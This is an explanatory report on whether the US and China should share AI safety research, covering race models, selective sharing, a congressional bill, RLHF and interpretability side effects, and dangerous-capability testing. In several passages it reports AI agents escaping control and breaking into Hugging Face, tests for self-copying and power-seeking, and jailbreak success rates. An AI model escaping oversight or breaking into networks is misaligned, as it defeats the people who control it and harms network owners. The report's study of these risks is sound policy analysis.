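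Much of this depends on the assumption that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by adding a parameter *m*, "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead matters. A leader whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 73 per cent when *m* is 10. When *m* is low, the outcome depends largely on luck, so a state gains little by cutting safety. They suggest governments that expect rapid progress will tend to believe *m* is high. The race objection should therefore worry people most if they think a lead of a few months could decide the contest.

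The worked case also assumes that both states can see the gap. Disclosing capabilities affects whether they can see it, whereas leaking know-how changes the gap itself. Armstrong and colleagues warn against disclosure between bitter enemies, but in the newer model this warning holds only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9, secrecy was more dangerous than openness until *m* reached about 6, after which openness was more dangerous. Openness does harm when rivals discover that they are close and cut corners to win, but it helps when they discover that they are far apart, because the weaker side then has less reason to take risks. The United States rushed to build missiles after 1957 partly because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

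A leak has a different effect when states keep their capabilities secret, because each state then sets its safety according to its own capability. Stronger states choose more safety because they are more likely to win anyway, so a follower that secretly gained know-how would become more careful. A leader that didn't notice the gain would carry on as before, so it wouldn't have the reaction that creates the danger in the worked case. This result assumes idealised players, though, and a real government might well detect the change.

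The worked case is the least favorable to sharing because it assumes that only the winner uses the technology. If the leader always wins, nobody benefits from a safer follower. Advocates of sharing assume instead that Chinese systems will be widely used whoever is ahead, and the incidents of 2026 support that assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's tests also add to the risk. Total risk rises, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Under these conditions, a method that made the follower's systems safer could be worth some loss of lead.

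Both models assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so research can't improve this tradeoff. If the two countries jointly discovered a method that halved the loss of speed for both, the leader could maintain twice as much safety at any given gap, up to the maximum. In the example, the safety level would return to 0.75 despite the halved gap, exactly cancelling the harm from the leak. But if the leader already had the method and passed it on, only the follower's loss of speed would shrink. The follower would become a stronger competitor, and the leader would have to reduce its own safety to stay ahead. Joint research therefore looks better in this framework than sharing a method the leader already has.

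A leader might also share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the follower stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Each time the leader learns something new, it hands over something older, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes. Sharing knowledge can work where paying cash fails because it keeps the follower close enough to threaten a new race, whereas a leader that pays cash has no reason to continue once it is far ahead.

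Sometimes both sides will accept such a pact only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower very close behind would rather try to win, while a leader very far ahead has little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries. In one example from *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), both sides accept the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but not when it is one or three ahead. The example depends on high stakes and on everyday AI advances valuable enough to keep even a distant follower in the race. If those advances are less valuable, a large gap can be enough to prevent a race.

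This result supports sharing in exchange for restraint, but China has not offered to stop building advanced AI. The knowledge in the model is also mostly ordinary technical progress, although it can include ways to operate a system safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Stafford and Trager wrote with Allan Dafoe, identifies a risk in sharing without such a bargain. A follower that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so sharing that helped it catch up could end that restraint.

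A more recent model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), comes closer to the actual dispute by separating the two kinds of knowledge. In the model, know-how that spreads from the leader speeds up the follower's progress, while the follower's own safety knowledge lowers its risk of catastrophe. Sharing can therefore do harm by passing on know-how and good by passing on safety knowledge, and the balance depends on how much of each a particular exchange would transfer. A discussion of when to stop a release might reveal almost no know-how, while an unpublished training method could reveal a great deal.

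## The case for sharing some subjects and not others

The two countries could therefore discuss when to stop a release without sharing their unpublished training methods. People who favor this selective approach judge safety research by what a rival could do with it. They mostly agree that general procedures are safe to share and that unpublished details of how a model works are not. They disagree about tests of dangerous capabilities, which matters because Bessent says the two governments expect to discuss testing.

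### Four risks in four areas

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic sorting of subjects. It assesses four areas of research against four risks. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager.

One risk is that joint work makes AI more capable everywhere. A country that wanted those gains for itself would object even if its rival learned no more than it did. Another risk is that the work helps the rival in particular, through the results or through knowledge and equipment shared during the project. Cooperation could also expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers might have to explain to the rival how that infrastructure works. Finally, a partner could use the project for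 sabotage, perhaps by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software.

Verification does well on this test because it mostly confirms claims that someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run probably doesn't make the model more capable. The parties can also agree in advance what an inspector may see, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is an exception because it could uncover properties the developers didn't know about.

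The other risks in verification come mainly from hardware. To design a tamper-resistant chip together, two countries might need to know a lot about each other's existing chips, and an inspector in a data centre might notice how its owners protect it. A dishonest partner could also build in a flaw that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

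Protocols, meaning agreed procedures and standards, carry little risk as long as negotiators only write down what they all already know. Agreeing on them requires no access to another party's models. The two sides could agree on a common definition of an AI incident, which the new US–China channel still lacks, or on standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft without describing their own defences. The main danger is political. Chinese organisations have pushed through international telecommunications standards that suited them, and trade rules then let China justify enforcing them on foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse uncommon.

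They find infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters and software for running experiments, a harder case because most of it works equally well for building stronger models. But they add that so much AI infrastructure already exists that a little more may not matter, and that a rival's misuse of a shared system would be harder to hide. Some testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, also reveals few secrets.

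Evaluation is the other harder area, even though a test doesn't itself improve a model. Elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance during a test, may do the same in ordinary use. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to build that skill track their progress. Joint testing may require access to the other side's models and systems, which some companies already refuse to give. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report mentioned in Semafor's *Debatable*. These concerns don't apply much to a joint test of whether models produce false or biased statements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise avoiding cooperation on evaluation altogether.

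Bucknall and colleagues' reasons depend on the level of detail at least as much as on the subject. A very detailed protocol on a national security matter could give away more than a general discussion of testing, so a rule that simply allowed cooperation on protocols and barred it on evaluation would be too crude. The four areas also leave out alignment training and interpretability, the subjects people argue about most. Bucknall and colleagues did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a government might gain little from cooperating in the areas where their ranking suggests it would probably lose least.

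### The disagreement over testing

Guest and Williams drew up their list of lower-risk topics a year earlier. The governance topics include how developers carry out risk assessments and outside audits, what each country has learned from regulating AI, which "red lines" nobody should cross, and how to keep dangerous systems away from third countries. Participants could also discuss how a catastrophe might happen, as long as they kept to published research.

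The list includes three kinds of technical safety research. Multi-agent safety is meant to keep AI systems safe when they interact. Power aversion is meant to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to seek. Anomaly detection is meant to detect when a system behaves strangely, for example because an input is very unlike its training data. Guest and Williams expect these methods to add little to capability, and some could reduce it. A power-averse system might do worse at tasks that need a lot of influence, and an anomaly detector can cause delays and false alarms.

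They would also share some technical details of dangerous-capability evaluations, which seems to conflict with the later paper. They choose which details to share by separating offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, which would help a misaligned system escape human oversight. A model that can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control has an evasive capability. They would share methods for testing evasive capabilities but not offensive ones, because they find it hard to imagine how a rival could directly use a model's ability to escape oversight against another country.

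The disagreement arises partly because the papers cover different activities. Guest and Williams consider conversations, in which nobody gets access to a model. Bucknall and colleagues also consider joint testing exercises, where a partner could compromise the systems used. But one of their objections, that elicitation techniques can improve a model's general performance, applies to conversations too. Guest and Williams partly concede this, saying that methods for testing whether a model can replicate itself might help anyone who wants to build better agents, including for offensive purposes.

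Their distinction has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped control and broke into Hugging Face. Getting out of a restricted test environment and getting into someone else's network probably require many of the same skills, so a method that brings out one ability may also bring out the other. Sharing a finished test for self-copying still seems safer than sharing a test for bioweapon knowledge, but a cautious government would leave out the techniques used to raise the score.

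### Sharing how to look

Knight and Singer offer a simpler rule in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They advise the two governments to focus on "how to look for risks rather than the specifics of what they find". Under this rule, the two sides would discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses. They could discuss how to use language models in place of human attackers, or how to test a model that browses the internet by itself, without discussing the specific tactics that make a model misbehave.

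They apply the same rule to experiments in biology. To test whether a model helps people make something dangerous, researchers can put volunteers with different levels of expertise in a secure laboratory and compare those who have the model's help with those who have only published literature. The two countries could discuss laboratory security and which harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones, but would not reveal how their experts get the most help out of the model or how much biological knowledge they consider unsafe.

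This rule guards against both of the harms that Guest and Williams describe. Withholding the tactics prevents a know-how leak, and withholding the results prevents capability disclosure. But the rule also covers some results that would be safe to share. Knight and Singer themselves cite American government research which found that R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard techniques for getting round DeepSeek's safety controls worked 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American systems. Telling DeepSeek about such flaws could help the company fix them, and reveals little about American models beyond the comparison itself. The rule makes more sense for findings about one's own unreleased models.

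It also fits badly with the planned incident channel, since a useful warning has to describe what one side found. Governments could treat warnings as exceptions, but they would need to decide in advance how much detail to include, because nobody will have time to negotiate during an emergency.

### What experts think is possible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September 2026 summit. Seven of the raters were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that talks would make real progress, and on its value in reducing serious risks.

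Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful that it was feasible. They rated only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix security flaws in open-source software above 50 per cent for feasibility. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He thinks the subjects involving weapons and non-state actors scored well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments mostly want the same thing.

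The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals. He also took some of the topics from an earlier paper on promising subjects for dialogue, so respondents were partly choosing among ideas already judged promising. Feasibility in his survey means political feasibility. He points out that China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, a decision unrelated to whether those talks leaked secrets.

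This helps explain why the survey's leading topics include biological and chemical weapons, even though Guest and Williams advise against sharing technical details of tests in this area and Bucknall and colleagues warn of sensitive national security information. Both governments fear terrorists armed with a pathogen, which makes the subject politically easy to discuss, but the same danger makes technical details risky to share. Officials could still discuss how to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, which Bessent named as the focus of the planned talks in May 2026, without exchanging the questions that testers put to a model.

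### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

Two members of Congress have tried to write a selective rule into law. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, and Kevin Kiley, a California independent, planned to introduce the bill on 22 September 2026, according to a press release from Liccardo's office carried by Targeted News Service.

The bill would remove legal barriers that prevent American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. IANS does not name the barriers, but export controls on unpublished technology are a likely candidate, since they can apply to knowledge as well as goods. The bill would also require the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding safeguards with China, covering model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting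 and ways to verify compliance. The talks would focus on loss of human control, alignment failures, weapons of mass destruction and major cyber risks. A government hotline would handle emergencies.

Participants could not share proprietary intellectual property, information that might support distillation, or sensitive information about cybersecurity and national security. The bill would give $100 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. The centre would bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing and verification. The State and Commerce departments would report to Congress every month on the negotiations.

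The bill therefore covers broad subjects but restricts the information participants may use within them. This is more flexible than the Hawley bill, which would ban a whole field. But the ban on proprietary information could exclude much, because companies own most of the unpublished methods for training and testing the best models. An engineer from such a company could describe what she had published and help write a new standard, but she would need to be careful when explaining why it should take one form rather than another. The ban on sensitive cyber information would also limit what she could say about one of the bill's main subjects.

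Liccardo's bill looks unlikely to pass in this Congress. Five days before the announcement, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills a House committee had approved in July had reached the floor. The House was not due back until November, and Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor. Like the Hawley bill, his will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

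### A calculation with invented numbers

A government applying the selective position could value each item separately. Let *B* be the safety benefit to the United States if China acquires the item, *L* the harm from what leaks with it, and *q* the chance that China would get the item anyway. Sharing the item makes a difference only if China would not otherwise get it, so the value of sharing is (1 − *q*)(*B* − *L*). The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary scale.

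| Item | Benefit *B* | Leak cost *L* | Chance *q* | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for when to stop a release | 4 | 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Unpublished design for recording a chip's use | 6 | 2 | 20% | 3.2 |
| Anomaly-detection method, unpublished | 4 | 1 | 30% | 2.1 |
| The same method after publication | 4 | 1 | 90% | 0.3 |
| RLHF refinement, unpublished | 5 | 8 | 40% | −1.8 |
| The same refinement after publication | 5 | 8 | 90% | −0.3 |
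| Unpublished technique for eliciting hacking skill | 3 | 9 | 30% | −4.2 |

Publication shrinks the harm from sharing the RLHF refinement from 1.8 to 0.3, but it also shrinks the gain from sharing the anomaly-detection method from 2.1 to 0.3. In this calculation *q* only reduces the size of an exchange's effect and never turns a bad exchange into a good one. If the staff time, security checks and political trouble of organising a meeting amount to a loss of 0.5, discussing the published anomaly-detection method is no longer worthwhile.

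The result changes if Chinese developers might know about a method without using it. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of learning the published anomaly-detection method anyway, but only a 50 per cent chance of adopting it unless someone persuades them. If a meeting made adoption certain, the expected benefit would be 0.5 × 4 = 2. The expected harm from the leak would be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, leaving a net benefit of 1.9. This is the best argument for meetings about public research. It applies to methods that developers have little commercial reason to adopt, such as a safeguard that slows a product down, but not to RLHF, which they already use.

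*B* and *L* are hard to estimate in practice. A government would have to guess how much safer a method would make Chinese systems, whether that would prevent harm to Americans, and what the Chinese army could do with the method. Officials who agreed on the formula could still reach opposite conclusions about almost any item in the table.

### Keeping to the line in conversation

People reveal things in conversation that they would leave out of a paper, sometimes just by their choice of subject. Guest and Williams give several examples. If someone mentions that her company has started red-teaming for a particular dangerous capability, listeners may conclude that its models have acquired it. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed biological weapons, the other may assume that the first has seen something alarming in its tests. These conclusions could be wrong, but a false impression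 can also do harm. Some advice about testing makes sense only for very capable models, so offering it implies that the speaker has one.

An agenda can prevent leaks of know-how more reliably than it can prevent disclosure of capabilities. An engineer can decline to explain a technique, but she can't easily discuss which dangers are most urgent without hinting at what she has seen. Guest and Williams acknowledge that many of their lower-risk discussions would be more productive if participants could cite unpublished results, so even well-meaning participants will be tempted to cite them.

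The invented numbers suggest how much risk of a slip a government could tolerate. If discussing stopping rules is worth 1.5 and revealing the hacking technique does 4.2 worth of harm, the discussion is worthwhile unless the chance of revealing the technique exceeds about 36 per cent. If the harm were ten times as great, a 4 per cent chance would be enough to cancel the benefit. A government could reduce the chance by sending people who don't know the most valuable secrets, but these people may also have less to contribute. Knight and Singer blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on a mismatch of expertise. They want researchers with deep technical knowledge and close ties to government to take part, but such researchers are likely to know a good deal that their government would want to keep secret.

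Some critics doubt that the choice of subject makes much difference. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that an AI dialogue with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. Limiting the subjects discussed would not stop someone from copying a visitor's laptop, but careful travel rules can reduce that risk.

### What selection leaves out

The selective position may also exclude the research that would help most. Knight and Singer would allow discussion of safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do, but not of anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. Filters work when a company runs a model on its own servers, but they work less well for the open-weight models that many Chinese developers release, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Making DeepSeek's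 models better at refusing harmful requests would mean changing how the company trains them, and training is where unpublished know-how is most valuable.

Interpretability presents a similar problem. An external filter might miss a dangerous flaw hidden in a model, and researchers would then have to look inside the model to find it. But Guest and Williams accept that many technical safety insights are likely to help a rival at least a little. Much of the work on verification, by contrast, seems safe to share, but its main benefit depends on an agreement to limit AI, which the two countries do not have.

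Some subjects are both useful and safe to share. Guest and Williams think multi-agent safety could be an especially valuable subject for the United States and China, because systems with different owners can together cause harm that no single owner can prevent. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading algorithms disrupted financial markets. Research on such failures may still reveal details of the systems involved, but American and Chinese researchers could reduce that risk by running experiments on open-weight models that both sides already have.

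## Whether alignment and interpretability methods make models more capable

Anyone who wants to share some safety research and withhold the rest must know which methods also make a model more capable. Researchers call such a gain a capability externality because it is a side effect of safety work. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example, as do Guest and Williams, who add a case from interpretability. The evidence that RLHF makes models more capable is much stronger than the evidence for the interpretability case.

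### What RLHF added

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, a model that only continued text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a sample of requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. It then applied RLHF, using the contractors' rankings of the model's answers to train the reward model. The imitation step used only about 13,000 requests, the reward model 33,000 and the final reinforcement learning step 31,000.

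Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no clear improvement on bias.

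Both kinds of improvement came from the same training. People comparing two answers usually prefer the one that completes the task, and they also mark down answers that are false or abusive. The reward model combines these preferences into a single score, so training for a high score improves usefulness and behaviour together.

But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the last step. RLHF therefore seems to have added little to what GPT-3 knew. It mainly made existing abilities much easier to use. A rival would still want that benefit, which extends to tasks that were rare in the training data. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code, for example, and sometimes followed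 instructions in languages other than English.

The comparison with a model more than 100 times larger dates from 2022, when hardly any models were trained with RLHF. A developer who already uses RLHF would gain far less from learning a refinement of it.

### The argument over RLHF's impact

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. Some safety researchers later complained that this work had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), soon after the launch of ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers to contribute only a small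 part of total progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up.

A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design and easy access, and to the public's ignorance of how good language models already were. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on good examples and a later one trained with RLHF, and thought the difference was real but modest. The critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, notorious for its aggressive replies. He believed, based on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

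Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they put numbers on their claims. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Neither could test his guess, and Christiano was assessing the effects of his own work.

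Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if it wasn't, the work had done harm. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply supports RAND's point that a delay can matter even if Chinese researchers would eventually discover a method themselves.

### From interpretability to Hyena

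The interpretability case concerns the computation needed to process long inputs. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in the input with every other word, so doubling the input's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Engineers have therefore looked for mechanisms that work as well with less computation.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied a mechanism inside language models that they called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input.

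Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the skill to find out what attention could do that mechanisms needing less computation could not. They gave small models a string of symbols and asked them to recall which one had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100 per cent, while two designs that needed less computation scored 35.6 and 6.8 per cent. Guessing would score 5 per cent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these two designs could not remember what followed a particular event or compare distant parts of the input. They designed H3 to do both, and it also scored 100 per cent. H3 nearly matched attention on ordinary web text.

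Some of the same researchers then developed H3 into a more general design called Hyena. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) reports that, at 335 million parameters, Hyena needed 20 per cent less computation than an attention model to reach the same quality. It was also about 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention on inputs of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper describes the tests that guided the design as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability".

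So interpretability did contribute, by helping the designers see what was missing and giving them a quick way to test a remedy, but the components came mostly from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues credit earlier work on forms of attention that need less computation and on state space models, a much older way of describing systems that change over time. One of their two recall tests also predates Anthropic's research. Poli and colleagues tested Hyena as a language model only below a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced attention in the leading models.

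Large models, including Chinese ones, later used alternatives to attention that need less compute. In 2025 Moonshot AI published Kimi Linear, a design that uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its attention layers. Moonshot's engineers checked the new mechanism with a harder version of the older recall test. This suggests that Chinese developers can use such research as soon as it appears, but it is weak evidence that the design came from safety work.

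In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that interpretability has improved models in other ways. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a leading image classifier using a method that shows which parts of an image a model relies on. More recently, researchers noticed that some image models were storing general information in unimportant patches of a picture. When they gave the models a few blank slots for this information, performance improved. Potts thinks the best interpretability methods tend to be those that can directly improve models. But most of his examples date from before 2025, and he acknowledges that sceptics see little sign of interpretability in the field's biggest advances.

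A more recent method, called persona vectors, improved training without adding a new skill. Published in 2025 by researchers working with Anthropic, it finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. The researchers strengthened an unwanted pattern while training a model on flawed data, which made the model less likely to learn the trait itself. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell little or not at all. The method has some commercial value because any developer would welcome a more reliable model. The researchers ran their experiments partly on Alibaba's Qwen models, so Alibaba's engineers could repeat them.

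Potts also admits that he can't yet point to a clear safety success for interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Both the risk and the benefit of sharing interpretability research may therefore be small so far. The risk is probably greater for research into how models work in general than for a tool that looks for one particular flaw, because a general discovery is more likely to suggest a better design.

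### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares the test results of dozens of models to see how often safety and capability go together, which individual cases can't show. Its title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, for each safety test, they measured how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability.

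Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties, where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. The correlation ranges from −100 per cent for opposite rankings to 100 per cent for identical ones. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

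| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
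| Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied closely tracked general capability. Two measures of the same property can have very different correlations with capability. For example, a model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy in chat models because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore distrust verbal arguments about which safety research is separate from capability. This challenges Guest and Williams, who chose their low-risk technical subjects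 largely by such arguments.

But a high correlation doesn't show that a safety method makes models more capable. Bigger models know more, so they avoid more misconceptions even without safety training. To find out whether a method improves capability, researchers would have to test the same model's general ability before and after applying it, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The correlations are more useful as a warning about research goals, because if a team measures success only by a test that tracks capability, its most successful methods may be ways to build stronger models.

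This concern applies especially to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues found that the usual tests for it essentially measure general ability, and that some of the best models without chat training scored higher than many chat models on a test of preferred answers. A strong enough model can therefore make up for some missing alignment training, which again suggests that RLHF matters less than the InstructGPT comparison implies.

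The study did not cover interpretability or anomaly detection, which lacked well-established tests. Its exact percentages may not hold for models of 2026, because the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models to reason at length. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

### Methods with a cost

Some safety methods make a model less useful. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. DeepSeek's R1, for example, did worse than the company's previous model on a quiz of factual questions in Chinese. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek attributed this mainly to the model's refusal to answer some of the questions after safety training. Without that training, according to the report, R1 would have scored above 70 per cent.

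Removing harmful text from the training data can also make a model less capable. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the model produced less harmful text but became slightly worse at predicting language in general. Ren and colleagues found a similar conflict among 63 image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered pictures. The more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool.

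Misuse filters are usually separate programs that check requests to a model and its answers, and block those that look dangerous. They can't give the model new skills, though they may block some harmless requests by mistake. Someone who learned exactly how an American company's filter works might find ways around it, but would learn little about how to build a stronger model.

Even these methods can affect capability indirectly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. A company might wait to release a powerful model until it had a good filter, so the filter would bring the model's existing capabilities into use without adding to them. Developers also often use the same reinforcement learning to train models to refuse requests as to make them helpful. An unpublished way to make that training more stable would therefore help in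 training a model for almost any purpose, while a list of requests to refuse reveals little about how to train a model well.

### What Chinese laboratories already use

Chinese researchers have used RLHF for years and have published their own versions. In 2023 a team at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, in which people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a "cost model" on the harmlessness judgements. It then trained the language model to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. In simplified form, the training maximises *R* − *λC*, where *R* is the reward and *C* is the cost. The weight *λ* rises when the expected cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is well below it. The team published its code and data, so American developers could use the method too.

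In 2024 DeepSeek published a new version of the reinforcement learning step, called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. Using the group's average saves memory and computation, because the usual method needs an additional model to estimate how good an answer should be. American developers of open models have since adopted the technique.

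DeepSeek used this algorithm to train R1 to reason, mostly by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In a later stage it also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. By early 2025, a leading Chinese developer had preference training, refusal training and a reinforcement learning method that foreigners wanted to copy. Chinese laboratories probably had all the basic alignment methods by 2026.

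Chinese developers may still lack skill in applying alignment methods, or may put less effort into it. Either could explain the weak resistance to jailbreaks that American government research found in DeepSeek's R1-0528. American companies also keep many of their training details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a Chinese engineer would learn from those details.

The most serious leak would probably come from unpublished details of preference training, such as how to get consistent judgements from contractors and how to stop a model from earning high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. An operator could use these details to make a model serve almost any purpose. Explaining Safe RLHF or the original InstructGPT recipe would give Chinese developers almost nothing new, and sharing filters or lists of forbidden requests would do little to help them build stronger models.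 Unpublished interpretability findings need case-by-case decisions, with more caution about those that explain how a model handles long inputs or learns from examples. Scalable oversight also calls for caution, at least until researchers can show that a method improves supervision without simply producing a stronger model.

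## What knowledge of how to test models gives away

Chinese laboratories already have the basic alignment methods, but Bessent expects the two governments to exchange knowledge of how to test models. A dangerous-capability evaluation draws on several kinds of knowledge, because testers have to choose a threat, write tasks that represent it, draw out the model's best performance, score the results, compare them with a threshold and report what they found. Measuring a model doesn't improve it, but a rival would still gain a good deal from learning how Americans do some of these steps. It would gain almost nothing from learning how they do the others.

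In 2026 the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its published evaluations carry the old name. Its current mandate is to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assess both American and "adversary" systems. It is also meant to ensure American dominance of international standards, a goal Chinese evaluators are unlikely to share.

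### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

Naming the threats that models are tested for reveals little if the description stays general. CAISI says publicly that it concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which any rival could have guessed. A detailed threat scenario is more sensitive because it can show where the testers think their own country is weak.

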